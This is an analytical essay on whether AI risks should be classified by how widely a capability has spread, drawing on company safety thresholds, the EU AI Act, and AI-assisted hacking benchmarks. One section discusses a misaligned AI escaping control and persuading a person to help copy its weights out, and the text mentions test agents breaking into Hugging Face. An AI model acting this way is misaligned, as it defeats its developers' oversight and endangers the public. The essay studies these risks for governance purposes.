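AI companies' safety policies come closer to measuring spread, because some of their thresholds specify whom a model would help. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's stated reason was that such a model "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this sort of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. In March 2025 Anthropic added another threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

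Other companies have made similar distinctions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rated a model "High" in biology if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to help for a "low-resourced actor", and a version later that year referred to actors with low to medium resources.

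Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. Safety levels used to determine the required safeguards, but notes on them are now in an appendix. The older thresholds are therefore best read as examples of how a company can take account of the user, not as a guide to its current rules.

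As models improve, they should cross these thresholds in the reverse of the order in the three-stage claim. A fairly weak model may tell a student something useful that the staff of a state weapons programme already know. Helping the staff takes a better model, which is why Anthropic attached stricter safeguards to the threshold for state programmes. A model therefore becomes useful to novices before experts, whereas a fixed capability spreads from well-resourced actors to poorly resourced ones as it gets cheaper.

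The thresholds also concern what a model could do for a type of user, whether or not such users can get it. Suppose a model would enable any of a million biology graduates to make a weapon. It crosses the novice threshold whether its developer publishes the weights or gives it only to laboratories with 5,000 staff in total. But at most 5,000 people gain the ability if it is restricted to the laboratories, while a million could if the weights are published. If one person in a million is willing to attack, the expected number of willing people with the ability is 0.005 with restricted access and 1 with published weights.

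A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know this, since it can control access but cannot easily change what the model would do for a novice. The trials of AI help with laboratory work showed that this is still difficult to measure. To classify a risk across society, someone would have to combine the threshold with a count of the people who can obtain the model or comparable ones.

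Hacking thresholds depend less on the user. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" rating by carrying out attacks without human help. Using such a model takes little skill, so the difference between a novice and an expert matters less, and the number of possible attackers depends mainly on how many people have access.

### User counts in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model gets this label if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, two of which concern use: the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the European market. The law presumes that this reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

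These are actual counts, which means a model can receive the label as its use grows even if its abilities stay the same. But they measure commercial reach, so a popular writing assistant would score much higher than a hacking model with 500 criminal customers. They may also miss people who download a model and run it privately without registering. The kind of spread that matters for misuse does appear in one of the law's recitals, which explain its aims. That recital refers to ways AI could lower barriers to making and using weapons.

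The presumption based on computing power has the opposite problem, because it can stop covering a dangerous capability just as more people become able to train models that have it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that first required exactly 10^25 operations would need only a tenth of that after about 1.3 years, or ln(10) / ln(6). The most expensive models would still meet the threshold, but later models with the same dangerous ability could fall below it. The Commission can address this by changing the threshold or designating such a model individually, but somebody has to notice the model first.

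### Tucker's scores for dual-use technologies

The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker developed a framework that includes spread as a variable. In his 2012 book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, he assesses biological and chemical technologies by how likely each is to be misused and how well governments could control it.

The risk of misuse depends on how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm it could do and how soon someone could misuse it. Accessibility includes whether an individual, a group or only a state can afford the technology, which is almost the same as its stage of diffusion. Ease of misuse covers the expertise and tacit knowledge required. Separating accessibility from ease of misuse is useful because equipment can be on sale to everyone while the skill to use it remains rare.

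Tucker judges how governable the technology is by five other factors: whether it takes the form of equipment or information, how mature it is, how much it combines different fields, how fast it is advancing and how widely it has spread between countries. Spread therefore counts twice, because wider access raises the risk of misuse and international diffusion makes the technology harder to control. Governments should find it easiest to act when a technology is rare, which is also when the danger from individuals is least visible.

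Repeating the framework's assessment can show change over time. The American exploit EternalBlue would have scored low on accessibility while it was secret and very high after the leak. But the framework assesses only misuse, so it could show that more people were able to attack, but not whether accidents or rivalry between states were causing more harm at that point.

### One hazard in every scheme

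The table applies each scheme to two cases of the same deliberate act, an AI-assisted attack on a company's network. In the first, only one state's intelligence agency has the capability, using a model it built. In the second, anyone can download a suitable model, and a criminal carries out the attack.

| Scheme | Only the agency can do it | Anyone can do it | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
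| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional, post-deployment; cyberattacks | The same | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | AI race | Malicious use | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | No clear fit; structural if rivalry is the cause | Misuse | Yes |
| Clare | Misuse | Misuse | No |
| Chin | Intentional, one agent, direct | The same | No |
| OpenAI's hacking threshold | Depends on the model's ability | Depends on the model's ability | No |
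| EU AI Act | Outside the law if solely for national security | Systemic risk if the model is capable or widely used enough | Possibly |
| Tucker | Low accessibility | High accessibility | The score does |

The categories in the second and third rows change because the attacker is different, regardless of how many other people could have carried out the attack. Storm-0940, which Microsoft links to China, used Artex when anyone could obtain the program. Under the 2023 scheme, its campaign fits cyberwarfare, which falls under the AI race, while a criminal's attack with the same program in the same week would be malicious use. Under Google DeepMind's definition, both would be misuse, provided that the developers of the underlying models had not intended such attacks.

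## Should AI risks be classified by how far a capability has spread?

A stage-indexed classification would label each AI risk with a hazard at a stated level of capability and how far that capability has spread. "AI-assisted hacking" would be incomplete because it gives neither the level of capability nor who has it. A full label, with its date, would be "Taking over a hardened company network without human help; one developer; December 2026". The label would change when a new kind of actor became able to carry out the act, even if the act stayed the same.

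The label has to include a level because the same hazard can be at several stages at once. In December 2026, AI-assisted hacking was at different stages for three levels of ability:

- Anyone could automate known attacks on badly protected systems with Artex and a cheap model.
- Anyone with enough computing power could probably complete a long attack on a small, weakly defended network. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had scored almost as high as Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.
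- Only OpenAI was known to have models that could take over a hardened network unaided, and it relied on safeguards to keep its customers from using them that way.

Neither "public" nor "restricted" describes hacking as a whole, because many people can do some kinds of hacking and only a few can do others. Toner's distinction between a fixed capability and the frontier leads to the same conclusion.

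A useful capability level specifies the act, the target and how much human help the AI needs. AISI grades its short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to ten years or more in the field. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, recommends such levels as a stand-in for real-world risk because detailed threat models are hard to build. It adds that a full threat model would have to consider how widespread access affects the balance between attack and defence. A capability's diffusion stage would supply some of that information.

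### A worked example

The table illustrates the scheme using one level of hacking ability, which is completing The Last Ones without human help. The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The leading risks in the table are judgements based on a few months of events.

| Stage | Empowered actors | Leading risks | Sign that the stage has been reached | What would widen access further |
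|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | The company, and anyone who steals its model | Accidents in testing, misalignment, theft | The first model completes the attack | A competitor's next model, or theft by a state |
| Several developers and states | Rival companies and some intelligence agencies | Racing and spying, more accidents in testing | A second developer's model completes it, or a state is found using one | Access for partners and paying customers |
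| Many organisations | Approved companies, laboratories and public bodies | Careless use, malicious employees, stolen accounts | Outside organisations can use the ability | Published weights, a leak, or a reliable way past the safeguards |
| The public | Anyone who can rent or buy suitable computers | Criminal misuse, with the earlier risks continuing | A model without effective safeguards reaches the same level | Cheaper computing and easier tools |

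Within weeks of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer will rarely be the only one with such an ability for long, because its competitors are working on the same general skills.

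The public stage probably began in September with GLM-5.3, but the date is uncertain because a high score on an index is only indirect evidence that a model could complete this particular attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when at least two companies had this level of ability, so that accident belongs in the row for several developers. The first row also lists accidents, because a lone developer has to test its model too.

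### What a stage label would improve

A fixed label can still correctly describe what a tool does after it has become misleading about how dangerous the tool is. EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into Windows computers both before and after it was stolen from the NSA. A dated label showing how far it had spread would have changed from "one state" to "the public" on 14 April 2017, 28 days before the WannaCry attack. The new label would not alone have prevented the attack, because many organisations had not installed the available patch.

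The danger can also change after a release, even without a new model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. If users can get past its safeguards, its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical, and additional training can weaken the safeguards further. The framework therefore recommends setting explicit triggers for retesting a model. The events in the last column of the table could likewise serve as triggers for reviewing the label.

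That column would also encourage people to prepare before access widens, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra. Early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, so the company expanded its tests of safeguards and security controls without waiting for a final rating.

Forecasting when the next stage will arrive is harder. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from 2025. Adding that lag to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement would have predicted a public equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3 appeared in September, so even someone who planned for the earliest date would have been about a month late. The label can show which change to prepare for, but the forecast of its date needs a margin for error.

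### Stages that overlap or reverse

Access does not always widen in the order the table shows. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing's partners on the day it announced the model, so dozens of organisations had access weeks before GPT-5.5 matched it. If a developer published a new model's weights immediately, the ability would spread from one company straight to the public.

Access can also narrow. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, and a company can withdraw a closed AI model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its capabilities will rarely return to an earlier stage of spread, though better defences can make them less harmful.

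The scheme can still work if its stages only describe who has access to a capability at a given date, because the label could then skip a stage or go back one. But the scheme could not support a forecast that every capability will pass through all four stages in turn.

Risks also accumulate as a capability spreads. Storm-0940, the group Microsoft links to China, used Artex when criminals could use it too. If an official read the label "the public: criminal misuse" and moved staff away from counter-espionage, the label would have done harm. Wide use also brings structural risks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two that no one can predict by testing a model alone. In a monoculture, so many organisations depend on one model that a subtle flaw in it appears everywhere. In a cascading failure, AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets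 react to one another until a small problem becomes a large one.

The table accounts for risks accumulating by keeping the earlier ones in its last row. This makes the public-stage label more accurate but less useful for setting priorities, because it includes nearly every kind of risk. An official would still need to know which risk was largest, and the evidence for that ranking is the weakest part of the scheme.

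### Misalignment before any spread

Classifying risks by how far a capability has spread works worst for an AI system that escapes human control. Such a system could do its greatest harm while one company was still training it, before any customer, criminal or rival state had access. Chin places most countermeasures for a sudden loss of control before deployment, such as stopping development when a model comes close to automating dangerous amounts of AI research. A government that treated "one developer" as the safest stage would be least prepared for this risk during the stage when those countermeasures are needed.

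A defender of the scheme can reply that the stages are not a scale of severity. The first row lists misalignment, and an analyst could put it first for any model with enough autonomy. That avoids the worst misreading, but the stages still fit loss of control poorly. They record which people can use a capability, while in a loss of control the AI system acts without anyone choosing to use it. The system's abilities and aims and the security around it then matter more than the number of people with access.

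Misalignment could cause a capability to spread. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI system that gets a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the company. The spread would then result from the harm, so a classification based on spread would change too late to warn of it.

Toner excludes loss of control from her argument about adaptation, and it would be sensible to exclude it from a scheme that classifies risks by how far a capability has spread. Such a scheme suits fixed capabilities that people might misuse, but misalignment needs a separate assessment that starts during training.

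### Measuring the stage

Judging how far a capability has spread requires knowing who could use it in an attack, including actors who hide what they can do. A secret state programme could reach a given level of capability years before anyone outside knew. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the risk of one type of attack, the experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities.

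The choice of test also affects when a capability appears to have reached the public. AISI measured a lag for GLM-5.2 of four months on short tasks and almost seven on long attacks, so two analysts using its results could disagree by almost three months about when that happened.

Even the terms for different attackers are vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic, a coding company, described a malicious actor with three months, a million dollars' worth of computing and the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, but other policies used terms such as "low-skilled" without defining them. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no particular attacker for hacking or weapons of mass destruction. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, had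 largely published nothing of this kind, although they cannot withdraw a model once it is released if they misjudge its users.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang also discusses a scheme from the research organisation RAND that sorts attackers into five tiers. One tier is a single person who is proficient in information security, has a few weeks, and can spend up to $10,000. An attack could be classed as available to "the public" if a person like this can carry it out.

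With definitions of this kind, an analyst would only have to find the least-resourced type of attacker who could succeed, which is easier to test than how many attackers could. In principle, testers could give such a person a model, a budget and a deadline, and see whether a simulated attack worked. Secret capabilities would still be hard to assess, so the label would be more reliable for what anyone can download than for what states possess.

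### Labels that change

A label that changes is harder to compare over time. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI developers reword their safety policies, records some important changes. One policy ruled out the external release of any model with a "high" risk, but a later version allowed such a model to be deployed if the developer had reduced the risk enough. One threshold originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, and later covered only a model that "has been used" to do so. Someone who compared only the names of the thresholds could miss both changes.

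Organisations might also apply the same stages differently. Zhang cites a study of six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance standards. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 38 per cent of the divergence arose because the agencies assessed different attributes. AI evaluators could disagree in a similar way if each defined "many organisations" for themselves.

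If a risk's label changed as the capability spread, a company's legal duties could change too. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids some of this uncertainty by defining catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. This threshold stays the same however many people have a model. Assessments of whether a model could contribute to such an event can still take access into account, so the estimated risk can change as the model spreads.

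If the people maintaining a classification published their rule for changing a label, dated each change and kept the old versions, readers could tell whether a risk had changed category because more people had access to the capability or because someone had rewritten the definition. That would answer much of the objection about comparison.

Developers could also use the label "public" to excuse added risk. Many judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing tools. Suppose each release raised the total by 10 per cent, and its developer called this acceptable because similar models were already available. After ten releases, the total would be about 2.6 times as high (1.1^10). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. *Open Problems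 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that organisations lack a common baseline, so total risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

Fixed capability levels offer some protection against a series of small increases. If a new model could do something its predecessors could not, that ability would get its own label, which would start by listing it as held by one developer. The developer could not justify publishing it by pointing to a weaker ability that was already public. But this works only if each level is narrow enough. If one level covered everything from simple attacks to almost taking over a hardened network, many small increases could still fit inside it.

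### Are accident and misuse good categories at all?

Even an accurate measure of spread is of limited use if the risks listed for each stage are badly chosen. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse misrepresents existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses reckless developers, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most of the risk is structural, like that of climate change, because people who do not want a disaster accept some chance of one when they expect to benefit.

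Several people defended the terms in the comments. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replied that people are often blamed for accidents. The official inquiry into the 1979 reactor failure at Three Mile Island called it an accident and still assigned a good deal of blame. Byrnes also found the distinction useful for newcomers, who tend to assume that warnings about AI are about people using it to kill. Rohin Shah, who later helped write Google DeepMind's description of its four risk areas, thought that "structural" excused people more than "accident" did, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

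The disagreement over the word "accident" is partly about connotation, and a clear definition can settle much of it. Krueger mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes agreed with this objection and gave the example of two countries sending AI systems to war. If each system did what its own side wanted and everyone died in the crossfire, the result would be neither misuse nor an accident in Byrnes's sense. A scheme with a structural category can include this case, so it avoids Krueger's main objection. But a similar objection would apply if the scheme assigned a single cause to each stage of a capability's spread.

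*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because one event can involve malice, incompetence and bad incentives together. For example, a company rushing to publish a model before a competitor might skip a test that would have revealed a serious weakness in the model's safeguards. A criminal might then use the model to attack a hospital.

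Such causes do not divide neatly into shares. Suppose the model would lead to 100 successful attacks. Ending the race between the companies would prevent 60 of them, a more careful test 50, and arresting the criminals 90. These add up to 200 because attacks that could be prevented in more than one way are counted more than once. It would therefore be meaningless to say that misuse caused 45 per cent of the harm (90 out of 200).

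This affects the three-stage claim as well as the table. "Rivalry is the largest risk at this stage" can mean that reducing rivalry would prevent more harm than a comparable effort to reduce carelessness or malice, but not that rivalry accounts for the largest share of a fixed total. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts such comparisons. They are harder to make than a list of categories suggests, because an analyst has to estimate how much harm each countermeasure would prevent.

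A comment on the same post suggests that a legal scale of responsibility might work better than a single word. Someone may intend a harm, know that it will be a side effect, know that it might happen, fail to recognise a risk they should have, or have no reason to expect it. Experience can change where the same conduct falls on this scale, which the word "accident" alone would not show. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer that isolated its test agents poorly would find it much harder to argue that it could not have expected them to escape.

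### Access as a separate variable

Analysts could instead keep each risk's category fixed and record access in a separate field, as computer security already does in a similar system. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, an association that supports security response teams, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its Base metrics describe lasting properties of the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs physical access to the computer. A separate Threat metric, Exploit Maturity, records what attackers can currently do.

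Exploit Maturity has three substantive values. "Unreported" means there is no known public exploit code or attack, "Proof-of-Concept" means someone has published code that demonstrates an attack, and "Attacked" means there are reports of attacks or of tools that make them easy. FIRST explains that when easy-to-use code is public, the possible attackers include unskilled people. In effect, the metric records how far the ability to attack has spread without changing the description of the flaw.

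For EternalBlue, the system's Base metrics would have stayed the same throughout. In late March 2017, after Microsoft's patch but before the leak, an outsider who had seen no sign of an attack would have chosen "Unreported". After the leak, the right value would have been "Attacked", because a ready-made tool was public. The NSA had held the exploit for years, so the earlier value would have understated access. A separate field is easier to correct than a category, but it can still be wrong when a capability is used in secret.

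The system also shows how users may neglect such a field. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* calls the value of going beyond the Base score "often overlooked". Software makers typically publish only that score and leave customers to add the rest. If a customer adds nothing about the threat, the calculation assumes attackers have a working exploit, although only 3 to 5 per cent of catalogued flaws have a known one. This default is cautious, but it makes many flaws look more urgent than they are.

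An AI register would need a different default. Treating every new ability as public from the start would have been five months premature for hacking at Mythos Preview's level, while treating abilities as restricted until someone proved otherwise would leave no time to prepare. A compromise would be to assume an ability is public once the shortest recently measured lag for open-weight models has passed. Using AISI's July figure of four months, the register would have listed Mythos Preview's level of hacking as public in August 2026, about a month before GLM-5.3 appeared.

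The table compares three ways to record the level of hacking ability in the worked example.

| Method | Entry in early April 2026, before Mythos Preview's announcement | Entry in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed category | Misuse | Misuse | Does not show who can attack |
| Stage-indexed label | One developer: accidents, misalignment and theft lead | The public: criminal misuse leads, earlier risks continue | Mixes a fact about access with a judgement about risk |
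| Fixed category with an access field | Misuse; one developer has access | Misuse; public access | Users may ignore the field or leave it out of date |

A separate access field is the better choice for a shared database or a law. People can agree that an ability has become public but disagree about whether crime or state rivalry is now the greater danger, and a separate field lets them record the change in access without settling that question. The field also fits calculations like those of Murray and colleagues, which treat the number of attackers as a separate factor. The stage-indexed label is more useful for planning because it connects a change in access to the risks an organisation should prepare for. A planner could derive the label from the access field and revise it without changing the underlying record.

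Many entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository describe broad dangers, such as cyberattacks, that cover capabilities at every stage of spread. To classify an existing collection like this by how far a capability has spread, someone would first have to divide those entries by capability level, and then keep checking who had reached each level.
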